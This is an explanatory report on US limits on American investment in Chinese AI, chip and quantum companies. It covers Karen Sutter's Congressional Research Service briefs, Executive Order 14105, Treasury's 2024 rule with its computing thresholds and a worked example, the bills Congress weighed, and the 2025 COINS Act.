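# Karen M. Sutter's Congressional Research Service analysis of US limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips

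## Sutter's CRS work and the case for limiting US investment in China

Karen M. Sutter covers Asian trade and finance for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress. With Cathleen D. Cimino-Isaacs, a CRS specialist in international trade and finance, she writes a short brief on how the US government limits American investment in Chinese technology companies. Such limits are new, as the United States has generally favored open investment at home and abroad. Since January 2025, the Treasury Department has barred Americans from funding some Chinese work on advanced chips, quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI), and has required them to report certain other deals. Congress gave the program its own statute in December 2025, and Treasury proposed a broader rule in October 2026.

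### The author and her documents

Sutter has worked on China in both government and business. According to her biography at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), she was a senior China analyst at the CIA, directed strategy and analysis at the Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis, and advised senior Treasury officials, including the one responsible for investment security. Before joining the government, she led research and consulting at the US-China Business Council, whose members are American companies that do business in China.

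CRS works only for Congress and describes itself in its product disclaimer as "nonpartisan shared staff". Its analysts explain a problem, report who argues what, and list options or questions, but they do not recommend a policy. Phrases such as "some Members say", "opponents argue" and "Congress may consider" therefore recur throughout the brief, and Sutter does not say whether she thinks the limits are wise. This neutrality applies to American policy, so she is still free to characterize what another government does, and she is fairly blunt about Beijing's industrial policy.

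The Congressional Research Service first published the brief, IF12629, on April 8, 2024, as *Proposals to Regulate U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. By August 12 its title was *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, which later revisions have kept. The most relevant versions here are version 6, of December 10, 2024, which followed Treasury's final rule, and version 8, of March 26, 2026, which followed the new statute. Sutter has also written two longer reports alone, one on China's chip policies in April 2021 (R46767) and one on chip export controls in September 2025 (R48642).

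### What outbound investment is

Outbound investment is investment by US persons or firms in businesses or projects abroad. Examples include a venture capital fund buying a stake in a Beijing start-up, or a chip company building a plant in China or forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner. Broadly defined, the term also covers passive investment, which provides money but no control or management role, such as a pension fund's holdings of listed Chinese shares. Members of Congress disagree about whether to restrict passive investment.

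An export differs from an investment in that goods, software or technical data cross the border, and the Commerce Department can require a license for them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens inbound investment. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) describes it as an interagency body under the Treasury Secretary. It reviews takeovers that could give foreigners control of a US business, some smaller stakes in sensitive firms, and certain real estate deals.

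CFIUS can review a Chinese company's attempt to buy a Californian chip designer, but not a Californian fund's investment in that designer's rival in Shanghai. Export control officials may also lack authority over the investment, as long as the fund ships nothing that needs a license.

### The argument for limits

The case for closing this gap is that Chinese policy draws in foreign technology and presses companies to hand it over, that American investment brings know-how, contacts and standing as well as money, that China's military and surveillance agencies benefit, and that the older tools do not prevent this.

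Sutter documented Chinese policy on chips more than two years before the president ordered any limits on US investment. In *China's New Semiconductor Policies* (2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, she reviewed measures that Beijing issued between August 2020 and March 2021 to offer chip and software companies tax breaks, duty-free imports and financing. A production line at 28 nanometers or finer, for example, is exempt from corporate income tax for ten years. To qualify, a company must register in China as a separate legal person and hold its own rights to core technology, including at least five or ten Chinese patents in some parts of the industry. In late March 2021, guidance from China's planning agency closed an obvious loophole by requiring that a legally distinct business in China own the patents and that nobody outside China own or control them at the same time.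 Officials must also authorize the patents a company submits, which Sutter noted gives them an opportunity to decide which know-how the company has to transfer to China.

China backs these conditions with large amounts of state money. It created one national chip fund to channel an estimated $150 billion and announced a second, of about $28.9 billion, in October 2019. It aimed for production inside China, including at foreign-owned plants, to meet 80 percent of the country's chip demand by 2030, up from about 16 percent when Sutter wrote. Beijing has also used harder pressure. In 2015 its antitrust authorities fined the American chip company Qualcomm $975 million, made it license essential 3G and 4G patents to Chinese companies, and required it to enter a joint venture with the Guizhou provincial government. Sutter wrote only that the new policies "may violate" China's promise, in its January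 2020 trade deal with Washington, not to make technology transfer a condition of benefits.

This is good evidence about factories and joint ventures, where an American company wants something from the Chinese state and has technology to trade for it. It is weaker evidence about a venture fund that buys a tenth of an AI start-up, since the fund has no patents to hand over. Sutter ended by raising "the role of U.S. firms and capital" in China's chip market as an open question for Congress. She then listed conditions on federal research money, oversight of open-source collaboration, controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and new trade rules as options, but did not list a limit on outbound investment.

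### What American investors brought, and how much

The size of the state funds complicates the case for restricting American capital, because a government with $150 billion to spend on chips does not need a few million dollars from California investors. Advocates of limits answer that investors bring other things that matter more than their money. President Biden made that argument in Executive Order 14105, the August 2023 order behind the current program. Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs quote his list of "intangible benefits" in the December 2024 revision: standing and prominence, help with management, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to more financing.

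Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure American investment in Chinese AI companies in a February 2023 study. They searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, for investments in these companies from 2015 through 2021 and found 2,299 transactions. A total of 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those 401 transactions raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies. This was 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised over the period, but the researchers could not tell how much of the $40.2 billion came from American investors. Chinese investors alone made 92 percent of the transactions in which no American took part.

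Neither CSET's count nor the one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) supports the claim that Americans put $40 billion into Chinese AI. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), a CNAS commentary, describes $40.29 billion in 760 deals as money with which 243 US investors "funded" 474 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2023. That total is almost exactly the same as CSET's but covers nearly twice as many deals and a longer period, so the two counts are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

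The data partly support the point about intangible benefits. Of the American deals that CSET found, 91 percent came at the venture capital stages, when a young company has most to gain from advice and a known name. KrASIA's news report on the study, *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, describes American backing as a stamp of approval that attracts further money at home and abroad. Consistent with this, CSET's totals imply that the average transaction with an American participant was worth about $100 million, against about $37 million for the others. But the pattern would be the same if Americans simply joined the companies that everybody already wanted to fund. The CSET researchers called the investment limited, thought the expertise that came with it worth tracking, and advised policymakers to find out more before acting, and then to act cautiously.

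The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained records from five American venture firms with large Chinese portfolios for its February 2024 report, *The CCP's Investors*, and interviewed senior executives at several of them. The firms were GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. The committee found that they had invested at least $3 billion in companies that it judged to have aided human rights abuses, worked with the Chinese military or strengthened China's chip supply chain. More than $1.9 billion of this went to AI companies and more than $1 billion to over 150 chip companies. The committee also reported that venture firms had helped Chinese companies expand abroad, recruit staff, improve their management and find partners.

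One holding, Sequoia's stake of over $1 billion in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes up roughly half of the AI total. The committee listed about $510 million, a sixth of the $3 billion headline figure, under support for the Chinese military. It insisted that its results understated the true flows, because it had looked at only five firms and those firms had handed over limited information. That is fair, but the total may also overstate American investment. The committee counted investments from the firms' Chinese-currency funds along with their dollar funds because the two kinds of fund shared partners, networks and a name. Sequoia told it that Sequoia China's Chinese-currency funds had no American limited partners (the outside investors who supply a fund's money). Part of the total may therefore be Chinese money invested under an American brand, which matters for an argument about American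 capital but hardly for one about know-how and reputation.

All these figures predate changes in the market. Sequoia and GGV announced in 2023 that they would split off their China businesses. According to The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country's AI Prowess Rises*, US venture capitalists have sharply cut their investments in Chinese start-ups in recent years, although many still make long trips to meet the founders.

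Treasury's own count starts in 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the October proposal, reports about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments in the program's first 21 months, or about 57 a year. CSET's 401 AI deals over seven years average about the same, but this is a coincidence. Treasury's figure includes chips, excludes both banned and exempt deals, and comes without a dollar amount, so it cannot show whether investment rose or fell.

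Some Americans still back Chinese AI start-ups. In Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud describe how the US venture firm Benchmark Capital invested in the Chinese start-up Manus AI. Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore.

### Military use and the tools that already existed

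The argument linking US investment to Chinese weapons and surveillance rests largely on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded from this policy that no Chinese technology company is truly private. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, quote a milder argument from Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who says that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can.

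The committee's evidence shows that companies that took American money also worked with the army or the police, or later appeared on US blacklists. This is an association, and a tally of investments cannot show how much sooner any weapon or surveillance system arrived because of that money.

Opponents of the limits could accept all of this and still argue, as Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs reported in the April 2024 version, that sanctions and export controls were sufficient to deal with the security risks. Congress had acted on much the same view in 2018. While strengthening CFIUS, it considered outbound provisions, weakened or dropped them after business pressure and other objections, and tightened export controls instead. According to the brief, proponents replied that new measures were needed to preserve a market-based climate and to counter Chinese rules that induce or require companies to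 transfer technology. This reply is oddly indirect, because it repeats the complaint about Chinese policy without explaining why an export license would not catch the transfer.

The House committee found that one of the five firms it examined put more than $35 million into a chip company after the US government had blacklisted it for supporting the Chinese military. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's main blacklist, restricts what Americans may ship to a company but does not stop them from buying a stake in it. A year earlier, CSET had recommended a mechanism to stop such investment.

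Financial sanctions had a different gap. Treasury keeps a list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose securities Americans may not trade, but the list was designed around public companies. In *Statement for the Record*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Bauerle Danzman (2024) urged lawmakers to extend the list to companies that are not publicly traded, which are the ones venture capitalists buy into.

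An opponent could accept all of that and still argue for longer lists instead of a new program. Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, wanted narrow rules for whole sectors as the main instrument, with lists as a supplement. The CSET data give a reason to agree with her, since most American deals came early in a company's life, and a start-up raising its first money has seldom done anything that would put it on a list.

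Even a limit that closes the gap may achieve little if others take the Americans' place. Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs noted in December 2024 that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, had warned that foreign firms could take any market share American companies lost. In AI funding, the most likely replacements are Chinese investors, who already made most of the deals. China would then lose American advice and introductions but keep most of the money, so the value of the limits depends heavily on how much that help was worth.

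By March 2026, Congress had passed its law and the two authors had removed the exchange over whether existing tools were enough. But they kept the business groups' warning about foreign competitors.

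## How Executive Order 14105 and Treasury's 2024 rule work

The current limits rest on a national emergency that President Biden declared in Executive Order 14105 of August 9, 2023 (Federal Register, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, 2023). The emergency concerns the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities. The declaration gave the president powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. An annex to the order names China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern. The president must renew the emergency every year, and the latest renewal runs to August 2027 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries*, 2026).

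The order directed Treasury to ban investments that pose an acute threat and require reports of others that may contribute to the threat, but left almost all the detail to Treasury. The resulting regulations took effect on January 2, 2025. According to the law firm Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026), they stay in force until Treasury issues new ones under the COINS Act, a December 2025 statute. Under Treasury's October 2026 proposal, the old rule would still govern deals made while it applied.

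### Investors judge their own deals

Under the 2024 rule, the investor decides whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule, and bears the consequences of a mistake. No official examines and clears the deal, so it is misleading to call the program "screening". CFIUS, by contrast, reviews deals one at a time and can impose conditions on them. In the March 2026 Congressional Research Service brief, Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs list the absence of such a review among the order's main features. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the department does not intend to publish a list of the Chinese companies concerned.

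Investors do not need Treasury's permission for a notifiable deal. They must file a notification within 30 days after the deal closes and should expect only an acknowledgment in reply. The law firm Willkie anticipated in *Outbound Investment Control Regime Goes Live* (2024) that Treasury might set conditions after a filing, much as CFIUS does. The rule lets Treasury ask questions and request documents, but it provides for binding conditions only when Treasury grants a national interest exemption, which it expects to do only in exceptional circumstances.

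An investor therefore has to establish who is investing, in which company and technology, and through what kind of deal. It then has to determine whether an exception applies, which tier the deal falls into, and what the investor knew.

### Who is investing

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) defines a US person as any US citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. A Singaporean fund manager visiting New York is therefore a US person while she is there.

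A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but its American parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop it from making a prohibited deal and must report any notifiable deal it makes. "Parent" includes a fund's managing general partner and its investment adviser, as well as anyone with more than half of the votes in an entity or on its board. A California firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by making its Chinese investments through a Cayman Islands fund that it runs.

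Americans in senior jobs at foreign funds that no American controls may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited for a US person. Directing a deal means having the authority to make or substantially take part in the fund's decisions, alone or in a group, and using that authority to order, decide on or approve the deal. In the U.S. Treasury's examples, an American on an investment committee breaks the rule by voting for a stake in a private Chinese developer of quantum computers. An American accountant who examines the target's finances on management's instructions does not break it. The committee member can comply by staying out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations.

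Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs say this ban targets a potential loophole. The ban closes only part of that loophole, since the foreign fund can still make the investment once the American steps aside. It also does not cover notifiable deals, which an American at a foreign fund may direct without reporting.

### Which companies the rule reaches

The target must be a covered foreign person, which generally means that it is tied to China and works on a listed technology. A company is tied to China if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly run there, or if the Chinese government controls it. A company based elsewhere is also tied to China if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its equity, votes or board power. In Treasury's example, a foreign company counts as Chinese, wherever its offices are, because six of its ten directors are citizens of a country of concern and have neither US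 citizenship nor US permanent residence.

The rule also applies to some companies that do no sensitive work themselves. It covers a holding company in any country that has a stake, a board seat or contractual control in a covered Chinese business, if that business accounts for more than half of the holding company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. Investors must add together the percentages from several Chinese businesses, but only within one financial measure. For example, the rule applies if one business supplies 30 percent of a holding company's net income and another supplies 21 percent, because the total is 51 percent. It does not apply if the first business instead accounts for 30 percent of capital spending, because the two figures cannot be added.

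A Chinese subsidiary with no listed activity is not a covered foreign person merely because its parent is one. An American could invest in it, provided the money was not meant for the parent.

### Which technologies count, and in which tier

The technology normally decides whether a deal is prohibited or only notifiable. The main lines in the U.S. Treasury rule are as follows.

| Sector | Prohibited | Notifiable |
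|---|---|---|
| Chips: tools | Chip design software; equipment for volume chipmaking or advanced packaging; items made solely for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | None |
| Chips: design | Chips at or above the performance line in US export controls on advanced computing chips (3A090.a); chips for use at or below 4.5 kelvin | Any other chip |
| Chips: fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or less, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with 128 layers or more; DRAM memory at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less; gallium-compound, graphene, carbon-nanotube and 4.5-kelvin chips | Any other chip |
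| Chips: packaging | Advanced packaging, such as stacking chips in three dimensions | Any other packaging |
| Supercomputers | Machines using advanced chips with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet | None |
| Quantum | Quantum computers and their critical components; sensors for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use; networks for those uses, for secure communications or for linking quantum computers | None |
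| AI: computing | More than 10^25 operations in training, or more than 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
| AI: use | Systems designed exclusively for, or that the developer intends for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Other systems designed for those uses; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |

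The notifiable tier for chips is broad enough to include a Chinese company that designs simple chips for washing machines. Quantum technology has no notifiable tier, so US investors do not have to notify Treasury of quantum investments that the rule allows.

For AI, the computing test is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The prohibition threshold is a hundred times the notification threshold, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it is a tenth of the level for general models. Treasury had proposed several notification thresholds and, as Willkie noted, chose the lowest. The rule requires Treasury to reassess the thresholds periodically.

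Investors must count more than the computing used in the final training run. If a system combines several models, or a company trains a new model on knowledge transferred from an older one, they add up the computing used for each model. A company can also become a developer by substantially modifying another company's model, for example by removing its safeguards, though adapting a model only for internal, non-commercial use generally does not count. Including the computing behind earlier models makes sense as a way to prevent evasion, but a start-up that learned from a competitor's model may not know how much computing the competitor used, and its American investor is even less likely to know.

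The tests based on use apply no matter how little computing a system needed. The two tiers are hard to tell apart under these tests, because a company that designs a product partly for the army will usually also intend the army to use it, and that intention alone puts the deal in the prohibited tier.

A deal that would otherwise only require notification is prohibited if the covered foreign person appears on the Entity List, Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies or certain other US blacklists. This closes much of the gap that had let a venture firm invest in a blacklisted chip company. The rule still does not cover blacklisted companies that engage in none of its listed activities in chips, quantum technology or AI.

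### Covered deals and exceptions

The rule covers share purchases of any size, whether or not they give the investor control. It also covers purchases of convertible debt, which can later become shares, and the conversion may count as a second deal that needs its own notification. Other covered deals include loans that give the lender a share of profits or a right to appoint directors, joint ventures with Chinese partners anywhere in the world, and the purchase or development of land and other assets in China for a listed activity. The rule also covers outside investors in a foreign fund if they know that the fund is likely to invest in Chinese chips, quantum technology or AI, and the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover.

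The rule does not cover licensing, consulting or procurement contracts unless the parties use them to evade it. This fits poorly with the argument that American management help and contacts matter more than American money. The rule covers an American who buys shares in a Shanghai laboratory and then advises it as a board member, but not one who gives the same advice for a fee.

The largest exception is for publicly traded securities on any exchange in any country, and for US-registered index and mutual funds. Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs quote Treasury's aim of covering investments that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits". A small shareholder in a listed company usually conveys no intangible benefits. The investor therefore loses the exception if the purchase brings rights beyond standard minority protections, which include the power to block a sale of all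 the company's assets and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution.

Treasury loosened this exception in guidance of December 23, 2025, which Sidley summarized. An investor who commits to buy shares before a company lists can now rely on the exception if the shares are transferred after the listing. Treasury also now accepts Chinese shareholders' legal right to nominate a director once their stake passes a certain size, if similarly situated shareholders generally have that right. It had previously treated the right as going beyond minority shareholder protections. A right to appoint a director still rules out the exception.

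Outside investors in a private fund have a separate exception if they commit no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use their capital for a covered deal. The $2 million allowance does not apply to direct purchases of shares in a private start-up, even for $50,000.

An American company may also finance a foreign subsidiary it controls if the money supports work outside the listed technologies or maintains covered work that the subsidiary was doing before January 2, 2025. An American company can therefore keep an older chip plant in China running, but this exception would not cover a new line of advanced chips. Other exceptions cover employees' stock awards, binding capital commitments that investors made to funds before the rule took effect, and buyouts that remove all Chinese ownership and leave the company outside the definition of a covered foreign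 person.

### What the investor knew, and the penalties

The U.S. Treasury rule covers a deal only if the investor knows the relevant facts, so an investor who misses a fact despite proper inquiry has not broken the rule. Knowledge can mean actual knowledge, awareness that something is highly probable, or "reason to know". Under this last standard, Treasury may hold investors responsible for whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed, so they cannot protect themselves by asking no questions.

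Treasury judges an investor's inquiry on all the circumstances, including what the investor asked the target, what written assurances it sought, whether it checked public and commercial databases, and whether there were warning signs such as evasive answers. Written assurances help but do not guarantee protection. The standard works best against careless investors and targets that refuse to answer, and less well against a company that lies consistently, because an investor who checked properly and found nothing wrong may go ahead.

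The duty to inquire ends when the deal closes. If the company later moves into a listed technology, the investor does not have to sell or report, unless the change was highly probable at the time of the deal. If an investor later gains actual knowledge of a fact that would have brought the original deal under the rule, it must notify Treasury within 30 days, even if the rule would have prohibited the deal.

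IEEPA provides the penalties. In 2025, U.S. Treasury's *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty* raised the maximum civil penalty to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that the 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a new adjustment. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell. It cannot do either to a notifiable deal that the investor failed to report, though the civil penalty still applies.

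### A worked example

Suppose a US venture fund pays $20 million for 10 percent of a private company in Shanghai. The company has trained a general-purpose language model using 3 × 10^24 operations, does not intend to serve military customers and is not on any US blacklist.

The fund is a US person. The company is a covered foreign person because it is Chinese and develops an AI system above the 10^23 computing threshold. Buying its shares is a covered deal, and no exception applies because the shares are not listed and the fund is buying them directly. The deal is notifiable because the computing is below 10^25 and the training data are mostly not biological. Assuming the fund learned these facts through ordinary inquiry, it may complete the purchase but must report it within 30 days. If it fails to report, it risks a civil penalty of up to $40 million.

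If the company's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the deal would be prohibited. It could also be prohibited at the original figure if the company had built the model by transferring knowledge from another that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, because the two together would total 1.1 × 10^25. If the company's pitch to investors showed that the $20 million would pay for a training run above the threshold, the fund would probably have known enough for the prohibition to apply. If the company decided on that training run only a year after the deal, the fund could keep its shares but could not buy more while they remained unlisted.

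If the company intends its model to identify targets for the army, the deal is prohibited regardless of computing power. If the company neither designed nor intended the model for that use but the army later adopts it, the original deal remains notifiable. The rule therefore addresses declared weapons projects much better than the broader concern about military-civil fusion.

If the company is listed in Hong Kong and the fund buys 10 percent of its shares on the exchange, the fund does not have to report the purchase, provided it gets no special rights. This would be true even if the company's model were trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, although separate sanctions could still bar the purchase. A contractual right to appoint a director would bring the deal back under the rule.

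Moving the company's head office to Singapore may change nothing. The company still counts as Chinese if its managers run it from Shanghai, or if Chinese citizens without US citizenship or permanent residence hold half of its shares or board votes. If ownership and management have moved but a Shanghai subsidiary still trains the model, the Singapore parent is covered when that subsidiary accounts for more than half of the parent's operating expenses. Below that level, the deal is still covered if the fund knows that its money will go to the subsidiary. The investment is outside the rule only if none of these conditions holds. To check, the fund would need the company's ownership records and accounts.

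## The designs Congress considered and the law it passed

In their March 2026 Congressional Research Service brief, Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs date Congress's effort to regulate outbound investment to 2016. They distinguish four designs among the bills that followed: reporting alone, bans by sector, government review of each deal, and sanctions on named companies. The law Congress passed in December 2025 combines reporting, sector bans, and sanctions, but does not include government review of each deal.

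### Two early defeats

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) gave CFIUS more power over foreign investment in the United States. The original bill would also have let CFIUS review some outbound deals, such as joint ventures in which an American company contributed critical technology and the know-how to use it. Business opposition helped defeat that plan, and Congress relied on export controls instead. Export controls suit joint ventures fairly well because the American partner, unlike a venture fund, has technology to export.

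In 2022 the House included a case-by-case review of outbound investment in its version of the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. Negotiators dropped the review from the final law but kept a narrower condition that bars subsidized companies from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. That December, Congress passed a spending law that directed the Commerce and Treasury Departments to report on what an outbound investment program would require. The departments released status reports in March 2023, according to the April 2024 Congressional Research Service brief.

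### Reporting alone

Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed the mildest design in S. 2678, the *Outbound Investment Transparency Act of 2023*. Investors would have had to notify Treasury at least 14 days before a covered deal, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). The bill gave Treasury no power to ban investment in the sectors it covered. The Senate voted 91 to 6 to add its terms to the annual defense bill.

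The bill's supporters wanted information first. Casey told the Senate that with the reports in hand "we can begin to take control of our economic future", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights*. The CSET researchers had difficulty working out how much of the money in Chinese AI deals was American, which lends his argument some support. A compulsory filing could settle that question for new deals, but would require some paperwork and a two-week wait. It would not keep any money or advice out of China, and the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, noted that the bill's proponents meant it as a first step.

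In the Shanghai example, the fund would have had to notify Treasury two weeks before buying its $20 million stake, but could then have gone ahead with the purchase. Congress left the provision out of the final defense law despite the lopsided vote.

### Bans by sector

Michael McCaul and Gregory Meeks, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6349, the *Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), three months after Executive Order 14105. The bill would require the president to publish two lists of technologies and review them every year. Americans could not invest in technologies on the first list, and they would have to report deals involving those on the second within 14 days after closing. The bill exempted publicly traded shares and small passive stakes in funds, much as the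 2024 rule later did.

H.R. 6349 was looser than the 2024 rule in its treatment of American companies' own subsidiaries, since it exempted money sent from a US parent to an existing subsidiary in China, whatever the money was for. It was stricter on services because it covered new relationships to provide business services to a Chinese company. The bill would probably have applied to an American who advises a Shanghai laboratory for a fee, whose work the 2024 rule does not cover.

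A sector ban can reach a start-up that is too new to be on any blacklist, but it requires the government to keep technical thresholds up to date and investors to find out what a company is building. It also misses militarily useful companies outside the chosen sectors. H.R. 6349 had 16 cosponsors from both parties and passed its committee by voice vote, according to ProPublica's *H.R.6349* (2023). The committee itself claimed in *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks Restricting Outbound U.S. Investment into Chinese Companies* that conservative organizations and the Biden administration supported the bill.

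The bill's effect on the Shanghai deal would have depended on the president's lists. If those lists had used the 2024 rule's computing thresholds, the fund could have bought its stake and reported it within 14 days.

### Case-by-case review

The *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023* (H.R. 3136), a House bill, was nicknamed "reverse CFIUS". Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it with one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. Investors would have had to notify a new committee of 13 agencies 90 days before a deal. The committee would have had 45 days to decide whether to review the deal and another 90 to announce a decision, for a total of up to 135 days. It could have imposed conditions, or blocked the deal if conditions were not enough, but only if it had credible evidence of a risk and found most other laws inadequate.

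Officials with this power can weigh factors that a threshold cannot capture, such as who else owns the company or what rights the American investor will get. They can also remove the dangerous part of a useful deal and let the rest proceed. But H.R. 3136 applied the method to many sectors, including batteries, critical minerals, drug ingredients and cars, and it covered supply arrangements as well as investments. An American carmaker's new contract with a Chinese parts supplier could have required a filing, unless the committee's regulations had exempted it as ordinary business. Filings on this scale would have been a heavy burden for companies and the 13 agencies.

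The Shanghai fund would have had to file 90 days ahead, and the committee could have cleared the purchase, attached conditions or blocked it.

### Sanctions on named companies

Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, proposed targeting companies instead of technologies. As introduced in February 2023, H.R. 760, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023*, would have imposed full blocking sanctions on companies on the Pentagon's and Treasury's lists of Chinese military companies. Blocking freezes a company's property in the United States and forbids Americans almost any dealings with it, including trade and loans. Barr's September rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 760* (2023), would have targeted any company that Treasury found to be knowingly engaged in "significant operations" in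 China's defense or surveillance technology sectors. The president would have had to impose the sanctions but could have waived them for a year at a time.

Barr called this the "most severe set of financial restrictions" the House had ever considered, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Advances China Sanctions Bill Seen as ‘Most Severe’ Ever Considered* (2023). Yet the National Law Review (2023) reported that some business groups preferred a narrower, sanctions-based approach over rules for whole sectors. A blacklist is harsh on the companies it names, but investors can follow it easily because they only have to look up a name. Barr promised them "red light, green light" clarity, in Ripon Advance's *Barr’s Chinese sanctions bill passes one committee; one more to go*. Under this design, officials investigate each company, and Americans can invest in it until they finish.

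The Shanghai fund could have bought its stake without telling anyone, unless Treasury had already tied the start-up to China's defense or surveillance sectors.

### Combining sectors and sanctions

Bauerle Danzman's preference for narrow sector rules supplemented by lists follows from these strengths and gaps. The April 2024 brief attributes a similar view to unnamed experts, who said that adding sanctions to a sector approach could cover portfolio investment and ban investment in companies that the government already restricts for other reasons. For example, sanctions can cover an established arms maker whose shares trade in Hong Kong, which a sector rule that exempts public markets can miss. The drawback of combining the two approaches is that investors have to check both the company's name and its technology.

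By 2025 many legislators had come to support combining sanctions, investment bans and reporting requirements. In March a group of senators that included Republican Tim Scott and Democrat Elizabeth Warren backed the Senate's Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart China Act of 2025, which contained all three. So did the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 (COINS Act), which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense law.

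| | Countries | Targets | When investors report | How officials can stop a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2678 | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Six technology sectors, including chips and AI | At least 14 days before | No power to do so |
| H.R. 6349 | The same four, plus any the president adds to prevent evasion | Chips, AI, quantum, hypersonics, high-performance computing | Within 14 days after | Bans by regulation |
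| H.R. 3136 | Adversaries "such as" the same four, Cuba and Venezuela | Seven sectors, from chips to cars | 90 days before | Committee decision on each deal, or bans on categories |
| H.R. 760 | China | Defense and surveillance companies | Never | Blocking sanctions |
| COINS Act | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | The same five sectors as H.R. 6349 | Within 30 days after | Bans by regulation, plus optional investment sanctions on Chinese companies |

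### What the COINS Act requires and what it only permits

The COINS Act mostly turns the existing program into statute. The law firm Covington (2025) called the Act's expansion of the program modest, and Skadden expected no major effect on investment flows in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Skadden's title uses the old nickname "Reverse CFIUS", but the Act has no equivalent of the committee in H.R. 3136.

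The Act does not require Treasury to ban any deals. Under its main section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), Treasury "may" prohibit deals in the most sensitive technologies but "shall" require reports of the rest. If Treasury chose not to ban a deal in a prohibited technology, the investor would still have to report it. A future secretary could shrink the program to something close to S. 2678, except that investors would report deals afterward instead of beforehand. Treasury must also set up a process for finding deals that investors failed to report.

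The five sectors add less to the 2024 rule than they appear to. Sutter and Cimino-Isaacs list high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems as new, but the 2024 rule already banned investment in some supercomputers as part of its chip category. Only hypersonic systems are clearly new. Treasury may add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment. Some legislators did not want to wait for that process. In June 2026, Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan offered an amendment to the next defense bill that would add biotechnology to the statute.

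### A wider definition of a Chinese company

The Act may matter more for companies that have moved abroad. According to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, its definition of a covered foreign person includes a company "subject to the direction or control" of a country of concern, its leaders, or any company based there. Under the 2024 rule, control by a private Chinese company does not by itself make a company a covered foreign person.

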